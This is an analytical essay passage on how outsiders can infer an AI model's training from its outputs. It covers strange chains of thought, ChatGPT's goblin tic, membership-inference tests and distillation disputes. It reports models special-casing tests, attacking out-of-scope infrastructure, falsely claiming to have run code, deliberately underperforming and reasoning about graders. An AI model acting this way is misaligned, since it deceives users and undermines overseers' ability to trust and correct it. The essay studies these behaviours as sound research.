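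In a further comparison, with 100 answers to each question, the average correlation between readability and correctness was only 0.06, so unreadable chains led to correct answers about as often as readable ones. This is evidence against the unreadable text being a private language that works much better than English, but it could still help in some smaller way.

Anyone using this kind of evidence should first check that the model's accuracy matches its published scores, because text that looks like a product of RL may instead come from a faulty server.

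### Readable Claude and strange o3

The six Claude models in Jozdien's study wrote readable reasoning throughout, while o3's published reasoning was often hard to follow. Some observers inferred that Anthropic had trained Claude's chain of thought to look readable. In October 2025, a commenter on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* suspected this because Claude's reasoning seemed "unusually normal". Bronson Schoen, who worked on the paper that published many of o3's strange passages, has argued at greater length that RL on outcomes makes word meanings drift by default, so unusually clean reasoning is a sign that a developer has applied pressure to it, deliberately or not.

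The pressure towards readable reasoning could come from a direct reward for it. It could also come indirectly from rewarding clear final answers, which may make the reasoning clearer too because the same weights produce both. SFT on readable examples also adds pressure.

There are several rival explanations:

- Claude may have started RL with a clear reasoning style, which RL then had no reason to change. nostalgebraist favours this explanation. It still requires a source for the style, such as SFT on an earlier model's reasoning, but it doesn't require a grader that reads the reasoning during RL.
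- Anthropic may have used less RL on long reasoning. Jozdien raised this possibility because Claude gained less from thinking before it answered than other leading models did.
- Users may have seen edited text. The commenter on 1a3orn's typology who found Claude's reasoning unusually normal also raised this possibility.
- o3 may be the exception. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, nostalgebraist argues that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families also write much more readable reasoning than o3, including some models that are more capable and probably had more RL.

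Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what pressure the developers of Gemini or Grok applied, so those models don't count as evidence for either side. nostalgebraist objects that this makes Schoen's theory hard to test. If strange reasoning supports the theory, and unknown countermeasures can explain any readable reasoning, no observation of a closed model would count against it.

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the content of its reasoning, and its chains of thought were hard enough to read that DeepSeek took steps to correct this in R1. This supports Schoen's view that reasoning can become less readable without some form of pressure to keep it readable. But nostalgebraist found R1-Zero much easier to read than o3, so outcome-based RL alone may not explain how strange o3's reasoning became.

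Evidence from inside OpenAI further complicates the comparison. Schoen reports that samples from o3 after its main RL training, but before its safety training, contained far fewer of the repeated nonsense words. Some words had already acquired unusual meanings, but the worst repetition seems to have come from the later safety stage. That stage included SFT on the chain of thought, so training directly on the reasoning seems to have made it less readable here. An outsider who blamed the repetition on outcome rewards would probably have picked the wrong training stage.

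GPT-5's published reasoning contains some of the same odd words as o3's, but it may not be independent evidence, because the two models may share a base model or, as 1a3orn suggests, OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on o3's reasoning. Anthropic has since disclosed that graders saw some of Claude's reasoning during training, so the observers were right that there had been some pressure. That pressure may not explain why the reasoning is readable, since Claude also learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models.

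## Reading habits and faults in the model's behaviour

Even when the chain of thought is hidden, users can see the model's verbal habits, the code it writes and the claims it makes about its own work, including faults that no developer would want. These habits and faults are often better evidence about training than good answers. A correct answer to a maths question is likely under almost any reward, so the likelihood ratio between two candidate rewards is close to 1. But a program that passes its tests by printing the expected values is fairly likely if the grader only ran the tests, and much less likely if the grader also read the code.

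A fault in a model's behaviour can also mislead someone inferring how it was trained. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Someone who moved the coin and watched the agent run past it might wrongly conclude that the designers had rewarded running to the right. The fault came from the choice of training environments as much as from the reward.

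### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented fault is ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", whose cause OpenAI investigated and explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming.

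The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user pants2 reported seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, and once three times in four messages. One example was "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI investigated again and found that most of the mentions came from one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

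The setting's instructions might help explain the cluster, since they told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension with its language. But they are probably not the whole explanation, because PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions under the Nerdy setting rose by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unless OpenAI also rewrote the instructions, something in the model must have changed.

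OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was, but a small one could have been enough to reinforce the habit. If OpenAI used an algorithm like GRPO and eight rollouts were otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus for the only one that mentioned a goblin would give that rollout an advantage of +2.65.

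OpenAI applied this reward only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them.

Reusing a model's outputs as training data can spread a habit further. If a developer fine-tunes a model on text written during RL, the SFT examples will include words that the reward has made common. The model learns to imitate them and uses them more often in its next rollouts. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. A wider search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

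OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. So someone who tested only GPT-5.5 could not have linked the habit to a personality.

The explanation is convincing but incomplete. The most direct test would be to train a model without the reward, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this. It also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the blogger Ace Linguist dates the first "gremlin" in their own chats to November 2024, with GPT-4o, a year before GPT-5.1. The reward probably amplified an existing habit, much as the coin-toss reward did with Qwen's Python code.

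### What outsiders guessed about the goblins

In late April 2026, readers of the published instructions for Codex noticed that they barred GPT-5.5 from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless the user's query clearly called for it. People speculated for about a day before OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April. Arena, a site where people compare models, confirmed the trend in creature words by plotting their use in its own traffic. Outsiders could have made some of OpenAI's other findings too.

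| Finding | Who could have made it |
|---|---|
| Creature words became more common in later versions | Anyone with dated chats, or a site like Arena |
| They were more common under the Nerdy setting | Anyone who asked the same questions with and without it |
| Nerdy responses held 66.7% of all mentions | Only OpenAI, which has all the traffic |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Only OpenAI, which has the rollouts and their scores |
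| Mentions also rose in training without the Nerdy instructions | Only OpenAI, which could sample the model during training |
| The SFT data contained creature words | Only OpenAI |

Many of the people guessing at a cause blamed the training text. Someone replying to pants2 in March suggested that engineers use such words for hidden bugs, and that the words had either appeared often in the model's training text or been rewarded during tuning. Another person replied that the words might be a watermark that OpenAI had made too noticeable. Ace Linguist suspected text from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins, but had no dates to show that this text had entered the relevant models' training data in time.

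Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* raised the possibility that the words in the instructions were there to detect prompt injection, but suggested that a more random list would work better for that. It also mentioned suspicions of a publicity stunt, which an OpenAI employee who works on Codex denied.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected other theories. Andy Ayrey thought heavy RL on code might have taught the model to treat unexplained bugs as curses, and that this had spread to its general vocabulary. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their ratings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic said she hoped the explanation was something similar.

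The post also includes a small experiment, but its results were misleading. Its author asked five GPT versions for a one-word creature beginning with G, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When the prompt asked for a favourite word that begins with g and ends with n, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in only two of 50 responses. The author concluded that these results counted against human feedback as the cause, because a habit learned that way should have shown up in the tests. The author leaned instead towards explaining the habit by a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

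These prompts were about literal creatures and mostly called for one-word answers, whereas the habit was to mention creatures in playful metaphors. Other users had already found conditions more likely to bring it out. Ace Linguist saw the creatures in casual chats but never when giving Codex formal instructions. A commenter on the experiment had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and got goblins every other turn.

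Alexander's guess was the closest. He was right that a reward for style had gone wrong, but he thought the reward came from human raters, whereas OpenAI traced the problem to a reward for one personality. None of the guesses above mentioned the personality setting. With so many theories, one was likely to be nearly right, so his success doesn't show that outsiders can reliably identify a reward from a verbal habit.

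### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Reward hacking in code is a more specific clue to a model's training than a word it overuses. A model that special-cases tests writes code that detects the tests' inputs and returns the expected outputs, but doesn't solve the problem in general. A grader that only runs those tests rewards this code as much as a real solution.

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so training would encourage special-casing the tests most on problems that are too hard for the model. Suppose seven of eight rollouts make an honest attempt at such a problem and fail. If the eighth special-cases the tests, it alone gets a reward, and its advantage is +2.65. On an easy problem, most honest attempts also pass, so special-casing gains little. A model trained this way should therefore cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve.

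Liu and Hu (2026) compiled the information on reward hacking in 13 of Anthropic's model cards, and they use special-casing as their basic example. They report that Anthropic checks the rollouts from RL training for reward hacking. It started with an automated classifier for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and now generally uses its best current model to monitor the training of the next one. Anthropic is therefore monitoring the stage of training that outsiders suspect, but this monitoring alone doesn't show how much of the special-casing in a released Claude model began there.

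OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states directly that the company's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they arise in other tasks. To test whether the effect of this training carries over to new situations, OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that also cheated in tests by the research organisation METR, mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

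The card doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the penalty. It describes changes that OpenAI made throughout training to improve alignment, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in RL, but it doesn't report an experiment that changes only the grading. It also doesn't explain what had caused GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, so the rewards behind that fault remain unknown.

### Claiming work that the model didn't do

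Shortly before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research lab Transluce found that the model often described actions it hadn't taken. It claimed to have used a code tool that it didn't have, and invented the results. Transluce counted 71 cases in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, also made such claims, but less often than OpenAI's reasoning models. RL for reasoning therefore can't be the only cause, though it may have made the fault worse.

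Halstead and Westover explain how a grader could encourage false claims. Suppose a user asks a model to work through a procedure step by step in its reasoning, and the model takes a shortcut. Its final response can admit this or claim that it followed the procedure. A grader that sees only the final response can't check whether the model did the work, and the response that claims it did looks better.

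The false claim pays only if the shortcut is likely to give the right result. Suppose, for illustration, that a response that claims full work gets +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, while one that admits the shortcut gets +0.8 or −0.2. If the shortcut is right with probability $p$, the expected rewards are:

$$R_{\text{claim}}=p-(1-p)=2p-1,\qquad R_{\text{admit}}=0.8p-0.2(1-p)=p-0.2$$

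The claim earns more reward when $p$ is above 0.8, so a model trained with this grader should make more false claims when it is confident of the answer. Halstead and Westover found a similar pattern in o3-mini. One of their tasks involved code that searches for a number's factors. When they added a comment saying the number was prime, which gives away the result, o3-mini lied more often about how it had reasoned. This supports their account, but the comment may also have made the model skip the work more often, which would give it more occasions to lie.

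Some of o3's false claims can be explained without a reward. A model that learned from human text may write that it spent the weekend reading documents, because a person given the same task might write that. And if a model no longer has access to its earlier reasoning when a user asks how it reached an answer, it has to reconstruct the steps and may get them wrong. Rewards for exam-style answers could also contribute, because if "I don't know" always scores zero and a wrong answer isn't penalised, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

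OpenAI now measures how often its models misreport their own work but hasn't identified the cause. OpenAI's Astra card describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims that a model completed an action, ran a check or had access to a tool. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. The card doesn't attribute either difference to a particular reward.

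### Reasoning about the grader

A model that writes about how its answer will be scored seems to give an even more direct clue to how it was trained. In its reasoning, o3 occasionally wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment". Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In a 2025 paper, Apollo Research and OpenAI traced these remarks to o3's main RL stage, which came before its safety training. Over the part of the run they studied, the share of alignment test samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment environments at that stage.

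Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the same run more closely in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's story, such as looking for hidden tests. Metagaming rose in difficult engineering tasks as well as in alignment tests.

In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. In another test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. Evaluation awareness rose significantly over training only when a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose.

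OpenAI observed a very low rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments throughout this part of the run, which is evidence against o3 having learned to exploit its graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest instead that thinking about the grader helps a model get high rewards in general. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a related experiment in which a model increasingly favoured hints about the reward over direct instructions during this kind of RL.

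Later training then changed the rates again, in different directions for different tests.

| Test | Metagaming late in the main RL stage | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions late in the main RL stage | Misaligned actions in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
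| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

An investigator with only the released model and the log test would have seen almost no metagaming and might have concluded that RL hadn't encouraged it. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the drop in that test means the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

Other models show a similar rise during training. OpenAI's card for Astra reports a slight increase in metagaming that varied by dataset, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who worked on the 2025 paper with Apollo cites Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5. The card reports that evaluation awareness rose over training to about the same level as in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic trained the two models differently. Early in a small training run, the researcher's own team removed examples that showed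 evaluation awareness, but evaluation awareness still rose afterwards.

The speaker expects evaluation awareness in modern models from every developer that trains them with RL. If so, it may be some evidence that a model went through RL, but it can't show which graders the developer used, because many different graders would produce it.

### Asking the model about its training

One reply to pants2 was "why don't you ask the model?" The model's answer would be hard to trust, because RL changes a model's weights without giving it a description of the reward. It could draw on text about the model or on instructions from the developer, or it could be plausible but made up. A model's account of its rewards may be no more reliable than its claim to have run code on a laptop.

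Even during a task, models can be wrong about who is judging them and what the judge wants. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed the test to the wrong organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for many things related to deception or testing. It also called the same situation an evaluation at some points and a training environment at others.

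*Do models say what they learn?* examines a related question, whether a model's reasoning reveals a rule that RL has taught it. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, to approve or reject applications for \$5,000 loans. Each application gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, job, income and expenses. The reward treated approval as correct for every Canadian and rejection as correct for every American. It also gave points for using the right format, but didn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

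The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality never appeared in its reasoning as a factor in the decision. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after, usually in a summary of the application.

The model gave reasons other than nationality. In one pair of loan applications, a 65-year-old man earned \$63,265 and spent \$64,355. When he was Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and recommended the loan. When he was American, with everything else the same, it found a relatively high risk of default.

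The written reasoning still influenced the decision. The team took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and had the model decide again using the old reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality had mostly affected which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments then led to the decision, so someone could read all of the reasoning and still miss the rule.

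The team repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Only the rule that the applicant's income must exceed their expenses appeared often in the reasoning. Training tended to make the model mention an attribute more if mentioning it had correlated with correct decisions before RL, and less if it had not. RL can reinforce only what appears in the rollouts, so if a model never gives nationality as a reason, RL can't reinforce doing so.

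These results are preliminary and come from one small model. Its earlier training may have discouraged it from openly using nationality or gender as a reason, and another language model had to judge what counted as using an attribute. The rules were also simple enough to follow without written steps, and reasoning can reveal more when the behaviour is more complicated. The write-up cites Baker and colleagues, who found that advanced reasoning models usually did write out the significant reward hacks they learned in coding environments. Nobody in the loan experiment asked the model directly how it had been trained, so the results don't show how it would have answered.

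### Working from a fault to a possible cause

Changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications exposed the rule that did not appear in the loan model's reasoning. The same approach works for other faults. Suppose a closed coding model sometimes special-cases its tests, and an investigator wants to know whether a grader that only ran tests could have caused this.

1. Vary the setting, one feature at a time. The investigator can give the model the same problems with the tests visible or hidden, with easy and hard versions, and with or without an instruction to make the tests pass. Small changes can have large effects. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out attacks outside the scope of a simulated hacking exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, according to OpenAI's card. When the rules more explicitly forbade it, this fell to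 2 of 500.

2. Run enough trials in the situations where users reported the fault. If it occurs in 1% of responses, ten trials will miss it 90% of the time, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

3. Compare versions with the same prompts, tools and reasoning settings. Hidden instructions in a product can suppress a fault, as Codex's did with goblins, so access through the developer's programming interface is usually better. A sudden change between versions doesn't show which stage of training the developer changed.

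4. List the other causes and work out where their predictions differ. If special-casing disappears without the instruction to make the tests pass, the model may simply be taking the instruction too literally. If it persists and occurs mainly on hard problems with visible tests, a test-only grader becomes more likely. Imitation of an earlier model that had the same fault would predict much the same pattern, so this experiment can't separate the two.

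5. Write down what the fault leaves open. Special-casing could come from a few badly designed environments among thousands, and the developer may have fixed them since. It doesn't show that the developer meant to reward the behaviour, which algorithm it used or how long the training ran.

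## Testing for particular training problems and for copied reasoning

Faults such as special-casing suggest in general terms what a developer's graders checked. Some disputes are narrower, such as whether a developer used a particular problem in RL or trained a model on another company's reasoning. Both questions have yes-or-no answers, so researchers can count a test's errors on models whose training data they know.

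### Why RL leaves little trace in the probabilities

Membership inference means testing whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Researchers call items from the training data members and all other items non-members. The usual tests look for text that the model finds unusually easy to predict, which they measure with perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

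Here $x$ is a text of $n$ tokens. The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 1 if it predicts every token with certainty. Members tend to have lower perplexity. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, usually the bottom 20%, because a text the model wasn't trained on is likely to contain a few words that it gives very low probability.

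These tests suit pre-training and SFT, which directly raise the probability of a fixed text. In RL with a verifiable reward, the model writes its own solutions and the grader checks only the result. Training doesn't use the published solution, so there is no reason for it to become especially probable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, give this as the reason the older tests don't carry over to this kind of RL.

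Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared GRPO with SFT by training the open model Qwen2-7B each way on the same problems. They mixed 64 problems from MATH-500 into a training set of 640 questions and held back another 64 problems. Before training, the model solved each of these 128 problems in some but not all of 32 attempts, so GRPO had something to reinforce. The GRPO reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for putting it in a box.

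They report results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Training | AUC using loss (the logarithm of perplexity) | AUC using Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
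| RL, 10 steps | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RL, 20 steps | 0.494 | 0.500 |

By step 20, RL had raised the loss on the members' written solutions by 0.56, meaning the model had become worse at predicting them. But the loss on the non-members' solutions rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the test could not distinguish members from non-members.

The model's accuracy did separate the two groups. During RL, the share of attempts it answered correctly rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the non-members. The final gap of 8.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. More than half of the change in the gap came from the drop on the non-members. The gap is also a difference between group averages, so it can't show whether any single problem was in the training set. To interpret it, an outsider who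 saw only the finished model would have to know that the two groups had been equally hard to begin with.

### Comparing many answers to the same question

RL reinforces whichever of the model's own solutions succeeded, so its later attempts at a training problem should come to resemble those solutions. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, turned this into a test called Min-kNN Distance, which works as follows:

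1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of responses, defined as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Changing "x = y + 2" to "x = y + 3" takes one substitution in nine characters, a distance of 0.11.
3. For each response, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbour.
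4. Average the $k$ smallest of these distances. A low score suggests that the model practised on the problem.

The score uses the closest matches because responses don't converge on a single solution. When Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, its responses to most training problems settled into two to four recurring patterns. The responses converged most in their algebra, while stock phrases and restatements of the problem increased more slowly.

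Some of this convergence spread to problems outside the training set. The researchers counted three-word sequences of mathematical reasoning that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on other problems. Similar responses are therefore a sign of RL in general, and the test depends on the smaller difference between training problems and other problems.

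Across eight models, Min-kNN Distance had an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity, the next best method. Its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on the four that were published reasoning models. The members were problems from each model's RL training set, but the non-members came from other sources, including AIME and MATH-500. If the non-members are harder or written differently, the test may partly measure those differences.

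The perplexity results suggest that this happened. Perplexity should be nearly useless for RL data, yet it had an AUC of 0.72 on two of the published models. On the other four models, which the researchers trained themselves with controlled data, its AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. Min-kNN Distance ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 on those four, so it does seem to detect something beyond a difference in sources.

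The test needs no access to probabilities or weights, so it is one of the few that outsiders could try on a closed model. But Zhang, Yue and colleagues compared whole responses, including the reasoning. Someone testing a closed model may have only final answers or summaries, and short answers to a maths problem look alike whether or not the model trained on it.

### What access to the weights adds

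Liu, Zhang and colleagues developed a test that requires much more access. It compares the released model with the same model from just before RL, measuring how much the success rate on each problem has changed and how far the model's probabilities for its own responses have moved. The auditor therefore needs both sets of weights, or a close substitute for the earlier set, and a grader for the answers.

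With all of this, and with labelled examples from the same source as the training problems, the AUC was about 0.8. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which the auditor had to calibrate the test on public problems. The AUC could still exceed 0.7 if the auditor chose these problems and the RL method carefully. Calibration often carried over between models of different sizes, but less reliably between RL algorithms.

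The test works less well on problems that the model could already solve consistently before RL, because a problem gives GRPO no learning signal when every rollout succeeds. No test of the finished model could detect training on such a problem, so an auditor who finds no trace can't conclude that the developer didn't use the problem.

### A larger training run

Most of these experiments used small training sets or repeated the same problems, which makes each problem easier to detect. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested 12 methods in *WildTrace* on a run closer to normal practice. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three stages: SFT on 2.15 million examples, preference tuning on 260,000 pairs of responses, and GRPO on a pool of 170,000 questions. Before each stage, they set aside 250 random examples each of maths, coding, instruction following and general questions,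 so the members and non-members came from the same sources. For the RL stage, they chose members only from questions that had produced a non-zero advantage.

The best method had an average AUC of 0.529 across all stages and subjects. At the RL stage, Min-kNN Distance had an AUC of 0.571 on maths, the highest of any method on any subject, but 0.497 on coding, 0.469 on instruction following and 0.495 on general questions. Even the maths result is weak, because chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.026 with 250 problems in each group, and a classifier that used only the questions, not the model, reached 0.55.

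How often the model saw each question may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. The RL stage ran for 450 steps with a batch size of 64. If that means 64 questions per step, training used at most 28,800 questions, so the model probably saw most of them only once.

Detecting members also gets harder as the training set grows. In a separate SFT experiment, *WildTrace* kept the same members but increased the training set from 10,000 to 200,000 examples. By 100,000 examples, the AUC of the strongest method was already close to chance. Subtracting the score that another model gives the same text raised the AUC of Min-K% from 0.50 to about 0.73 at 100,000 examples. On the full SFT run, the same correction added at most 0.02 to any method's AUC.

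| Test | What the tester needs | AUC for problems used in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or Min-K% on the written solution (Dai and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Min-kNN Distance (Zhang, Yue and colleagues) | Many full responses | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Min-kNN Distance in *WildTrace* | Many full responses | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Comparison with the model before RL (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | Both sets of weights and a grader | About 0.8 |

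The developer of a closed reasoning model probably uses far more data than any of these experiments did, so the *WildTrace* results are the best guide to how the tests would perform on such a model. However, repeating problems many times could make those problems easier to detect.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a test that works fairly well can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a test might flag 70% of the problems that a developer used in RL and 30% of those it didn't. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.77, which is better than the average for Min-kNN Distance.

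Now apply the test to 1,000 problems, of which the developer used 50, or 5%. The test correctly flags 35 of the 50. It also flags 285 of the other 950. Only 35 of the 320 alarms are right, or about 11%:

$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.70\times0.05}{0.70\times0.05+0.30\times0.95}\approx0.11$$

An alarm raises the probability that the developer used a problem from 5% to 11%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 2%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.70/0.30, or 2.3, whatever share of the problems the developer used, but the probability after an alarm depends heavily on that share.

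| Share of problems used in RL | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 70% |

Most published evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row. Someone who applies the accuracy from these evaluations to a handful of suspicious problems is assuming that the developer trained on half of them.

Running the test again on the same problem doesn't help much. If the responses are alike because the problem has only one natural solution, they will be alike next time too.

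A stricter threshold helps only if the test still catches enough members. If the developer used 5% of the problems, half of the alarms will be right when the test flags members at 19 times the rate of non-members (a likelihood ratio of 19), for example 19% of members and 1% of non-members. But in the *WildTrace* experiment with 100,000 SFT examples, a threshold that flagged 5% of non-members caught less than 10% of members, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be right.

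### Claims that a developer trained on a benchmark

People who suspect a developer of training on a benchmark usually care about the whole set, not one problem. That is easier to test in principle, because the errors on individual problems average out. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the same test should flag about 150 if the developer used none of them and about 350 if it used them all. Chance would typically shift these counts by only about 10, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. If the developer used 5% of the benchmark, the test should flag about 160, which would be hard to distinguish from the 150 expected if it used none.

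This calculation assumes the false alarm rate is 30% for these particular problems. If the benchmark's problems happen to produce similar responses, the rate might be 50%, and the test would flag 250 of them even if the developer had used none.

*WildTrace* shows how large this effect can be. Zhang, Liu and Wei ran a perplexity test on pairs of text groups, none of which were in the training data. The test separated coding problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.908, from instruction-following tasks with 0.80, and from maths problems with 0.63. An investigator who assumed that the coding problems were the clean group would have wrongly concluded that the developer trained on the others.

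The comparison problems therefore need to come from the same source as the suspected ones. Newer problems are a common choice because the developer can't have used them, but they may differ in topic or difficulty, and even the dates in a text can reveal that it is newer. It is better for the benchmark's creators to keep a random part of it private from the beginning. If the public part then produces many more alarms than the private part, training is probably the reason.

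Outsiders also have trouble setting the threshold, because only the developer of a closed model has a list of known members. In a smaller *WildTrace* experiment that made members easier to detect, six methods averaged 72% accuracy on coding problems when the team set the threshold using known members and non-members from the same source. The average fell to 67–69% with examples from another subject, and to 60–64% with no labelled examples.

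Even good evidence from such a comparison may not show that the developer used the benchmark in RL, because SFT on solutions to the same problems could produce similar responses. Anyone who accuses a developer of having "trained on the test" needs to specify the training stage, since the available detection methods work much better for SFT than for RL.

### The accusations against Kimi K3

Claims about distillation raise similar problems and are more political. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it promised to release. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Citing US government information, he said Moonshot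 had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

The public evidence included a screenshot, shared by users, in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses. This shows that K3's training data contained text in which an assistant says it is Claude. But such text also appears on the web, and answers from OpenAI's models got into DeepSeek's pre-training data through web pages.

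Anthropic has better evidence about how people used its own service. In February, it accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The Insider reports that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through fake accounts. If the attribution is right, Moonshot collected a great deal of Claude's output. The figure doesn't show whether Moonshot used any of it to train K3, which came out five months later.

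Chinese officials had earlier called such accusations by American companies "groundless". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Others defended distillation itself. The Indian Express quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works". Kratsios also said that legal distillation had an important role and that he objected to doing it covertly on an industrial scale.

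Disputes like the one over K3 had happened before. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying one of its models to build R1, and Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June 2026.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

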